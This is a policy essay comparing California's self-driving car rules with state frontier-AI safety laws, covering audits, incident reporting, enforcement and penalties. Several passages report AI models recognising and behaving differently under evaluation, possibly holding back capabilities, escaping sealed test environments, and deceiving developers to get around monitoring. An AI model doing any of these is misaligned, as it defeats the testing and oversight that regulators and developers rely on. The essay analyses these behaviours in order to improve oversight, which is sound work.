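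Illinois's act requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and assess the company's internal controls. Auditors need technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must have no financial conflict of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company has to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

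The audit mainly covers paperwork, but it can extend to how the developer tested its model, because the act requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to testing whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor should check that the developer ran the test, compared the result with its threshold and followed its approval procedure. The act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether the threshold was sensible, so a developer could get a clean report by following a weak framework.

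The timing also limits what an audit can prevent. Large developers release several models a year, so a yearly audit would mostly cover models already in use. California's 2015 draft would have required the outside test before deployment and barred changes to the driving technology during the test.

Both schemes let the company choose and hire its examiner. The rules on conflicts of interest help, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Having the federal government assign evaluators, as some have proposed, would address that problem directly.

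### What could take the place of test miles

The closest equivalent to a test mile for a model is a trial, in which a tester might try to get dangerous instructions out of the model or give it a task in a sealed test environment where it has a chance to misbehave. The rule of three applies here too. If 50,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, the success rate for similar attempts is probably below 6 in 100,000. If users then made ten million such attempts a year, up to 600 could still succeed.

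Automated trials of an AI model are much easier to run than test miles are to drive. A company can run 50,000 trials without putting anyone at risk on a public road, and a law could easily require a million. It is harder to ensure that the trials resemble what will happen after release. Tomorrow's traffic on a given street will be much like today's, but people who want to misuse a model keep looking for methods that the testers missed, and they share the ones they find. Once they do, the failure rate measured in testing means very little.

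A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A driverless car that drove carefully only when it detected an examiner could meet any mileage rule without being safe, and a model that can recognize a test raises the same problem. A legislature that only required a certain number of trials would risk copying the weakest part of the car rules.

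California's sequence of stages would transfer to frontier AI better than its specific numbers. A developer could first test a model in a sealed environment, then give it to a small group of vetted users under close monitoring, and release it generally only after reviewing the results. The state AI laws do not require such a sequence. Developers would need to take particular care with the sealed stage, because models have recently escaped from test environments.

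Evaluations today mostly measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it behaves when it has an opportunity to deceive or disobey. They are good at finding problems but less reliable for ruling them out. A model that writes working attack code in a test clearly has that ability, but one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time, or may have held back. There is also no common pass mark. Each developer sets its own thresholds under the state laws, much as each carmaker decided under the 2018 rules whether it was satisfied with its own car.

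This makes safety cases attractive for AI as well, and researchers have begun to work out what one would contain. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Outside controls, such as monitoring and restricted access, would stop it even if it tried.
- The model is capable of causing a catastrophe but will behave as its developers intend.
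- Other AI systems that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

Evaluations most directly support the argument that a model is unable to cause harm, but that argument gets weaker as models improve. They give the next best support to arguments based on controls, because testers can attack the controls and count the failures, as a carmaker can with a pedestrian detector. Arguments from good behavior depend on knowing that the model acts the same way when nobody appears to be checking, and no current test can establish that. Arguments that rely on other AI systems have the same gap, because someone first has to show that those systems are trustworthy.

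None of the three state laws requires a safety case. A frontier AI framework describes how a company assesses its models in general, but in a safety case the company would have to argue that a particular model is safe enough for a particular release. A legislature could require this before anyone has agreed on a standard by following the approach in California's car rules. It would list the topics, let the developer choose its methods, and give an agency with outside experts the power to find the argument insufficient. An AI version should also restore the prompt notice of important changes that the DMV gave up, because a developer can change a model substantially between releases.

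## What companies must report

A regulator needs to know how driverless cars behave once it allows them on the road. From 2014 until April 2026, California relied mainly on the disengagement report, in which a company listed each time one of its test cars stopped driving itself because of a failure or for safety reasons.

### From a yearly form to a league table

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined the disengagements that companies had to report. In a car with a test driver, a disengagement occurred when the system shut off after detecting a failure, or when safety required the driver to take over immediately. In a car without a test driver, it occurred when the safety of the car, its passengers or the public required someone to turn the system off.

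Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by January 1 covering the 12 months to the end of November. The report gave the type of road, who or what had ended the self-driving mode, and a plain-language description of why it ended. It also gave the miles each car had driven itself each month.

Because companies reported their mileage, anyone could rank them by dividing each company's miles by its disengagements. Bosch's report, one of the first, due in January 2016, listed 625 disengagements in 942 miles, or about one every mile and a half, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that by 2019 at least one manufacturer was down to 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles.

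The California DMV was still warning in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". People used them that way anyway, since there was little else to compare. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog also used the figures in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* to argue that the cars still needed a person who could take control.

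### What the ranking really measured

*Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) examined 12 companies' reports from 2015 to 2022. Apple reported 83,423 disengagements, 83% of the total, while Waymo, with about seven times as many vehicles, reported 1,181. Apple's cars may well have been worse, but a gap that large suggests the two companies counted different things. According to *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, Tesla reported no disengagements in the first year and supplied no other data.

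The descriptions were often useless. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) describe an earlier study that threw out about 147,000 of its 159,840 disengagements because the two companies that filed them had labeled every human intervention "operator takeover". When Khan and colleagues analyzed the 2022 and 2023 reports themselves, they found distinct descriptions in only 4%. The DMV had never given companies a set of categories to choose from.

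Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements in those two years, sometimes as a precaution. The score therefore depended heavily on how soon a test driver lost confidence in the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that the rate can fall as drivers come to trust a car more, even if the car has not changed.

The most serious problem with the measure is that a company could improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. None of these studies shows that a company did this, but a public ranking gave companies a reason to.

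Companies also chose their own roads. In its filing for 2016, Waymo explained that most of its California miles were on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs, and its company drives 100,000 miles a year:

| Miles downtown | Miles in the suburbs | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
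| 50,000 | 50,000 | 50 + 5 = 55 | 1,818 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 5,263 |

The score nearly triples although the car is the same. Companies had to report whether each disengagement happened on a street or a freeway, but not how many miles they drove on each, so readers could not correct for this.

Most companies also drove too little to be ranked. Waymo drove 635,868 miles in the 2016 reporting year. An article reposted by Consumer Watchdog puts the total for all nine companies that tested that year at 656,503. The other eight therefore averaged about 2,600 miles each, so few that a few hours of poor performance could have changed a company's rank.

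### Why the reports were still worth having

*Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) calls the state's disengagement and crash reports the leading public data on critical events involving these cars. Companies such as Waymo had released large sets of camera and laser recordings for training software, but these contained no information on failures. The state's reports were hard to use. Some companies filed by hand, and the researchers took more than three months to turn the forms into a dataset.

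The reports were more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing two. They also showed roughly what went wrong. Where Khan and his colleagues could identify a cause, the most common was a wrong prediction of what another road user would do (24%), followed by poor planning of the car's own path (21%). An engineer at a rival company or an official writing a test could use this information.

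The DMV also enforced the filing requirement, suspending one company's permit for failing to submit its report, according to CollisionWeek. CollisionWeek also found that 33 permit holders had not tested on California's public roads that year. Without the reports, the state would not have known how many permits were in use.

The verdict on the disengagement report is *revised*, since the DMV replaced it after companies had filed it for more than a decade. The department could have acted sooner, because *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) had already identified several shortcomings in the rules.

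### Deployed cars and the San Francisco power cut

The 2018 rules required crash and disengagement reports only for cars under a testing permit. Once a company obtained a deployment permit, it could stop filing both with the DMV for its commercial cars, just as it began to carry the public. The California Assembly Transportation Committee found that companies kept sending the state their crash data anyway. Federal rules also required crash reports. But the disengagement reports left out most of the driving that mattered. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

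California legislators tried to close the gap with Assembly Bill 3061. According to the Legislature's summary, the bill would have required companies to report collisions and disengagements in both phases from July 31, 2025. It did not become law.

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco and Waymo's cars stalled, exposing a gap in the state's reporting rules. Waymo did not have to file disengagement reports for its commercial cars, and a car that stops without hitting anything does not produce a crash report. The Assembly committee noted that stranded cars had become common, yet the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news.

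Assembly Bill 3061 might not have helped much here. A disengagement required someone or something to turn the self-driving mode off, so a car that waited at a dark signal with its system still running would not have counted, even if fire engines were waiting behind it.

### The 2026 categories

In April 2026 the DMV abolished the disengagement report and put five kinds of data in its place.

| Report | What triggers it | Which cars |
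|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction makes the human driver take over | Cars with a driver |
| Immobilization | An empty car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless cars, in testing or deployment |
| Hard braking | Deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds that cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | Test cars only |
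| Miles driven | All driving in self-driving mode on public roads | Testing and deployment |
| Crash | The criteria in the federal crash-reporting order | Testing and deployment |

Companies must report failures, immobilizations, braking and miles starting August 26, 2026, after 120 days to prepare. Test data on failures and miles are due monthly instead of yearly. The California DMV also supplies templates with fixed fields, which should prevent more hard-to-read handwritten reports.

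The department dropped disengagement reports after the industry collectively opposed expanding them to more situations. Companies argued that many disengagements were routine or precautionary and had little to do with safety, and the studies support this. The replacement may not avoid the same problem, because a company must still decide why its driver took over. If the car misjudges a cyclist while every component works as designed, that may count as a malfunction because the definition includes degraded performance, but a company could reasonably decide that it doesn't. Wrong predictions and poor planning were the most common known causes of disengagements, so a narrow reading of the definition would exclude a large share of the useful cases.

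The immobilization report is a clear improvement. It records how many minutes the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether the company's other cars stopped at the same time. But it might not have covered most of the stops in the power cut. A stop counts only if a person must drive or retrieve the car, and the committee reports that Waymo's cars completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocked a lane for ten minutes and then moved off by itself, or after advice from a remote assistant, would apparently not count. Counting any unplanned stop of, say, two minutes or more in a traffic lane would have been simpler and would have included these cases.

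The braking trigger requires the least judgment from a company, because the car's log shows whether it was met. A car braking at exactly 5 m/s² loses only 2.5 m/s in half a second, so to reach the required drop of 3 m/s (about 7 mph), it has to brake for at least 0.6 seconds or brake harder.

The DMV wanted data on hard braking because other drivers often run into the back of self-driving cars. According to a study the committee cites, rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. The DMV limited the rule to faster roads partly to avoid collecting harmless cases, which means it gets no data on sudden braking on 25 mph city streets. It also dropped a plan to make companies explain each event, although they must still name the type of object that triggered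 the braking.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company seeking its first deployment permit to submit its test miles and the past year's crashes and braking events, along with immobilizations for driverless cars. Companies are now more tempted to keep their incident counts low because these figures can delay their business, whereas the old ranking affected their reputation.

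### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes. As well as self-driving cars, it covers level 2 driver assistance, which California's reports never covered. NHTSA has since amended the order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but under the 2025 amendment, in force since that June, they have five.

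The Assembly committee gave these counts for self-driving cars in June 2026:

- Companies had reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months.
- Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, and two deaths.
- California had 1,352 of all the reported crashes, Arizona 435 and Texas 237.

California's total is three times Arizona's, but that doesn't mean its roads or cars are three times as dangerous, because the order collects crash reports without the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists other obstacles: early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies find out about more of their crashes than others. For example, a company whose cars send back data automatically will learn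 of a scraped bumper that another company would miss.

A crash report also does not establish who was to blame. Sinha and his colleagues analyzed 259 crashes reported to California's DMV up to March 2020 and judged the self-driving car to be at fault in 12% of them. In nearly half, a person was driving it.

A fair comparison of driverless cars with human drivers needs the same kinds of crashes, similar roads, and a count of miles driven. Lin and colleagues cite the example of a study that compared 7.14 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human benchmarks. Waymo was involved in that research and had mileage data that outsiders lacked. California's new mileage reports could let independent researchers make the same kind of comparison if the DMV publishes them in enough detail.

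California has also protected itself against a change in federal policy. If NHTSA withdraws its order, companies must keep reporting California crashes to the DMV under the June 2025 version. Covington observes that the state and federal duties overlap, which makes some extra work for companies. The shared format limits that work, and losing the only national record of these crashes would be much worse.

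### Critical safety incidents in the AI laws

The state AI laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". As Davis Polk, a law firm, explains in its summary of New York's act, which uses the same criteria as California's, the term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
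- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to look for it does not count.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
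| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Developers will probably all work to the shorter deadlines. A developer that operates in all three states has to prepare a report within 72 hours for New York and Illinois, so it gains little from California's 15 days. In Illinois, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority has jurisdiction over the danger, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

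Developers mostly do not have to report near misses. Deception is the only item on the list that they must report even when nobody has been hurt and nothing destroyed. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but have not yet injured anyone, the theft does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule does not obviously fix this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. By the time an injury makes the theft reportable, the stolen weights may have spread widely.

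The same goes for the dozens of escapes from test environments that California's governor cited in November 2026. A company would not have to report a model that escaped by exploiting a software flaw if the model did not deceive its developer or hurt anyone. Much like the stalled cars in San Francisco, these escapes are a sign that something does not work as intended before it causes a disaster.

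The narrow definition sets the threshold so high that an office may wait years for its first report, and it could not tell whether the lack of reports meant that models were safe or that developers had been lucky. The argument for the narrow definition is that a broader one could overwhelm small agencies with trivial reports, and companies might word everything so cautiously that officials learned nothing, much as they did with "operator takeover".

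The public will see less of the AI incident reports than it did of the car reports, which anyone could read and which named the company. SB 53 exempts the AI reports from California's public-records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, starting on January 1, 2027, after the act's first year has ended. In New York, members of the public can also file reports, but the department may choose not to review them. The department can share developers' reports with other agencies.

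All three states would let a developer meet the reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Polk notes that none exists. If Congress or an agency creates one, the states should copy California's arrangement for car crashes and keep that standard's terms in force even if the federal government later withdraws it.

### Measures that companies cannot easily improve on paper

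A company could lower its disengagement count by choosing easier roads, defining disengagements more narrowly or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. A crash count is harder to lower in these ways because a police officer, an insurer or the other driver may have a record of the same crash. Emergency dispatchers in San Francisco also had their own record of calls about stalled cars. Outside records make it riskier for a company to mislead officials, but they don't prevent it. In 2023, the DMV accused Cruise of misleading officials about crash footage.

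Incidents at an AI developer have few such witnesses. If a model escapes a sealed test environment at night and an engineer shuts it down in the morning, perhaps only the company will know. The trigger for a report should therefore be an event that the company's own systems record automatically, as a car records its braking. One candidate is unauthorized copying of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Another is any connection from a sealed environment to the internet. Illinois's auditors, or others with similar access, could then compare the logs with the reports.

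Developers would also need to report an equivalent of miles driven, such as hours of testing. Ten escapes in 10,000 hours are a much worse sign than 20 in a million hours. Without the hours, a reader would see only that one company had twice as many escapes as the other.

Even a rate could mislead, because a developer can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose two developers each have 100 escapes in the same number of hours, but one monitors its models well and catches 80 while the other catches 20. A ranking by reported escapes would put the careless developer first, just as California's could reward the company whose drivers intervened least. Developers should have to report how much of their models' activity they monitor, and a regulator could test that monitoring by staging escapes and counting how many the company detects. Regulators should penalize companies for hiding incidents,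 because a penalty for each reported incident would give companies a reason to stop looking.

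## What a regulator can do when something goes wrong

Officials who learn of a dangerous failure also need the power to act on it. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state had issued no permit it could revoke. California issued permits, but until April 2026 its DMV could only suspend or revoke them.

### Arizona's letter to Uber

The day after Uber took its cars off San Francisco's streets in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that companies needed no special permit or license to test in Arizona.

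On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

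The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety culture and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

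Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive that he had directed the department to suspend the company's testing, The Express Tribune reported. Uber had already stopped testing in every city where it operated. Ducey called the death "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that companies put public safety first (Fortune, 2018). That expectation was vague, and Arizona had never asked Uber how it would keep its operators attentive, so it had no commitment to hold the company to.

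Under an executive order of March 1, 2018, Arizona would suspend or revoke a company's permission to operate if the company broke the law, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Energy. The order also let the head of the transportation department send a cease-and-desist letter to a company that failed to file a required safety statement, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars* explains. But only companies testing cars with nobody inside had to file the statement, so Uber, whose cars had an operator, did not.

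Ducey's suspension applied only to Uber. In November 2019 the NTSB found that other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had. It recommended that the state require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review each application.

Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, drew on the crash when it wrote testing guidance in July 2018. The permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application. Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania that December with a permit, two operators in each car and speeds of up to 25 mph. Pennsylvania's approach did more for safety than Arizona's letter because it changed how every company tested.

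### Pony.ai loses two permits

On October 28, 2021, a driverless Pony.ai car turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a center divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt. Pony.ai first reported the crash to federal officials on November 12, NHTSA records show. On November 19 the California DMV suspended the company's permit for driverless testing, the first suspension of its kind, according to Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021).

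The cause was a software fault. The California Assembly Transportation Committee explains that a diagnostic check could treat a tiny rounding error as a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system then shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix as a sufficient remedy for the three affected vehicles.

The suspension fit the problem fairly well, since Pony.ai could still test with a person at the wheel. But in May 2022 the DMV revoked the company's permit for that testing, citing numerous violations by its safety drivers, TechNode (2022) reported. This left Pony.ai with no permit to test in California. The department was concerned about the driving records of three of the company's 71 safety drivers, according to The Robot Report. Ordering the company to take those three off the road and check the others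 would have addressed the danger more directly.

By the end of 2022, the DMV had restored Pony.ai's permit for testing with a driver, but the company has since moved its operations out of the state.

### Cruise's halved fleet

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, and the state DMV have overlapping authority over robotaxis (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). In August 2023 the commission let Cruise run its robotaxis commercially around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck.

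The DMV thought these incidents called for a response, but it did not want to stop the service. According to the Assembly committee, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

The agreement to halve Cruise's fleet quickly limited the disruption, but it depended on the company's consent. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to either shut the service down or do nothing. Halving a fleet also reduces the number of incidents without fixing their causes. Less than two months later, a Cruise car was involved in the worst crash in the company's history.

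### The October crash and what officials saw

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023). Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

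Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the utilities commission. By the time Cruise briefed officials on October 3, more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging, including some of the presenters. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions instead of describing what had happened.

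| Officials | What Cruise showed or told them on October 3 | When they first saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that failed during the dragging, and a written report that omitted it | October 3 |
| California DMV | A video that ended when the car first stopped, according to the DMV | October 13 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, as many as six times | October 3 |
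| Utilities commission | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | October 19 |

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage. Cruise's employees said they had played the full video for the DMV, or tried to, despite a bad internet connection. Quinn Emanuel's technical review could not establish which video the DMV saw. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no government officials.

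Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead them. In its favor, Cruise had shown city officials everything that same afternoon, and they were free to tell other agencies. But the investigation had limits. Smith (2024) observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, although GM was also its client.

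Cruise's later admission also makes the firm's conclusion harder to accept. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report to NHTSA and did not settle what happened in the meeting with the DMV.

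### The suspension and its consequences

On October 24, three weeks and a day after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds, which amount to two complaints, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented or left out safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. It could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime.

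The DMV called this a suspension in its own documents, though some later accounts, including the Assembly committee's, call it a revocation. Before it would consider reinstatement, the department required Cruise to answer questions about the technical cause of the crash, the company's changes to its safety procedures, and why it had not shared the complete video at first. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

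The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November, and in December it announced 900 layoffs, about a quarter of its workforce, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

The financial penalties were small by comparison, about $2.1 million in total. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, dated September 26, 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also had to report regularly for two years on where its cars drove, changes to their software, known traffic violations and its own safety benchmarks. The criminal case added a $500,000 fine. The utilities commission's settlement added $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

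NHTSA had a strong case because its form required specific details. Cruise had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but its first two reports, on October 3 and 11, left out what the car did after it first stopped. If the form had required only a summary, Cruise could have argued more easily that it had answered truthfully.

The Legislature and the DMV wrote the DMV's suspension power before any company offered driverless rides, and it worked as intended when the department used it. The rules had no milder option, so the DMV later revised them to add one.

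### The restrictions added in 2026

Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit. It can:

- reduce the number of cars, in all or part of the area where they operate
- limit the places, road types, speeds or weather in which they drive
- shorten their hours
- require a test driver or support worker in the car under certain conditions

The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem. The DMV can also act if a company fails to answer a preliminary request for information. That would help in a case like Cruise's, where the DMV waited until October 13 for footage the company had held since October 3.

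An agency whose only sanction is a shutdown wants strong evidence before ordering one, because a shutdown takes a service away from passengers and may put employees out of work. Companies know this and can expect smaller failures to go unpunished.

Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $200 million, but the agency would order one after only one in 10,000 incidents in which the company's cars block a fire engine. The average penalty is then $20,000 per incident. If a fleet restriction would cost the company $1 million and the agency would impose one after one incident in ten, the average penalty is $100,000 per incident. With these invented figures, the milder sanction gives the company five times as much financial reason to prevent the problem.

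California officials rarely suspended or revoked a company's permit. The Assembly committee counts only two DMV actions against manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, in a program that at its peak had 58 companies with permits to test with a driver. The count is a little low, because Pony.ai lost two permits and the DMV also suspended a company that failed to file its disengagement report. But the threat of a shutdown probably helped persuade Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023. The 2026 powers let the DMV impose such a cut without the company's agreement.

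### Who can penalize an AI developer

In all three states with frontier-AI laws, the attorney general seeks the main penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's amendment cut the law's maximum fines by 90%. Illinois adopted the lower amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

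| Law | Maximum fine per violation | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.2% |
| New York, as first signed | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | 2%, then 6% |
| New York, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% |

The New York and Illinois penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements or does not follow its own safety framework. Both states can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement. That adds up to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of $500 million.

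Large developers all have revenue above $500 million, so these percentages are about the most a single violation could cost one of them. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.006%, or about half an hour's revenue. Even the original $30 million would be 0.06%. A cap set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the company.

The total also depends on how the law counts violations. Under the federal vehicle-safety law that applied to Cruise, each day of a continuing failure is a separate violation. If New York counted the same way, a report that was 30 days late could cost $88 million: $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29. If the whole delay counted as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million.

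Of the three laws, only California's could have let an attorney general bring a case by December 2026. Penalties under the New York and Illinois laws begin in January 2027. Illinois cannot penalize a developer for ignoring its own framework until January 2028, when the duty to have one begins.

### Whether other pressures make up for small fines

Defenders of the low maximum fines can point to Cruise. It paid about $2.1 million in penalties, but lost its driverless service in California, its chief executive and eventually its robotaxi business. The suspension of its permits was only one cause, since Cruise also chose to stop its cars in other states and GM chose to stop funding the business. Still, losing its permits hurt the company far more than the fines did.

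AI developers have no such permit to lose. Publicity and lawsuits could still hurt them, but both are weaker threats under the AI laws than they were for Cruise. The crash was public news in San Francisco, while the states keep developers' incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries. The New York and Illinois acts do not let private individuals sue over violations. An injured person may still be able to sue under ordinary liability law, but would have to show that the model, and not just the person who misused it, was responsible for the harm.

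Transparency reports and Illinois's published audits will give customers and journalists some information to act on. A company with a valuable reputation may take a bad audit more seriously than a $1 million fine. Publicity is less likely to influence a developer whose customers care mainly about price or performance.

The states could strengthen enforcement against false statements to officials without raising fines. New York and Illinois ask for the date of an incident, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could describe how a model escaped a test environment and leave out what it did afterwards, much as Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The form should require developers to say what the model did before, during and after the incident, and how they stopped it.

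### Correcting or halting a model

Morrison Foerster's summaries of the New York and Illinois laws list only financial penalties. They mention no power for officials to make a developer correct a model or halt its release. An attorney general might be able to get a court order under other laws, but that would probably take longer than an agency's own order. The DMV's suspension of Cruise, for example, took effect the day the agency issued it.

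If the Legislature added only the emergency shutdown power that California's governor proposed in November 2026, officials would have to choose between a fine of at most $1 million and shutting down a model that many people and businesses may rely on. The DMV faced much the same choice in August 2023, and officials would probably be just as reluctant to order a shutdown.

The DMV's 2026 restrictions suggest some intermediate measures for AI. An agency could limit a model to a smaller group of vetted users, which would be like reducing a fleet. It could make the developer switch off a dangerous function, such as running code on outside computers, while leaving the rest available. It could also require a person to approve the model's actions, which is roughly like putting a driver back in the car. If only the developer's employees use the model, the agency could restrict the kinds of research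 they give it.

These measures work only while the developer controls the model. Cruise could bring its cars back to a garage, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded. Since later restrictions would not affect those copies, an agency would need the power to delay publication.

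## Industry influence and competition between states

Officials have only the powers that legislators give them, and companies lobbied over those powers from the start. Google asked for the first driverless-car law. Five years later, GM backed a law that would have kept Google and Uber out of part of the market.

### Google and the first three laws

By January 2011, Google had quietly driven its prototypes more than 100,000 miles in California with an employee at the wheel. According to *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (The Associated Press, 2014), its team believed that driverless cars were almost certainly illegal. The company worried that a bad accident might prompt legislators to act and set the technology back years. That month David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator, suggested to Anthony Levandowski, then one of the project's leaders, that Google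 start in Nevada instead of California, and Google hired Goldwater.

Goldwater presented the bill to a committee on April 7 as an opportunity for economic development. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record that one member asked whether the developers had committed to working in Nevada. Goldwater replied that "it is hard to commit to be somewhere or do something".

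Nobody testified against the bill, even though a GM lobbyist was at the hearing to present its other half, a parking program for electric cars. The Associated Press says the bill passed too quickly for carmakers to influence it, but the lobbyist's presence suggests that speed can't fully explain the lack of opposition.

The hearing also shows why the state chose a special license endorsement, which later went unused. The bill had called for a new class of driver's license, but the state's DMV asked for an endorsement instead because it would cost less to set up.

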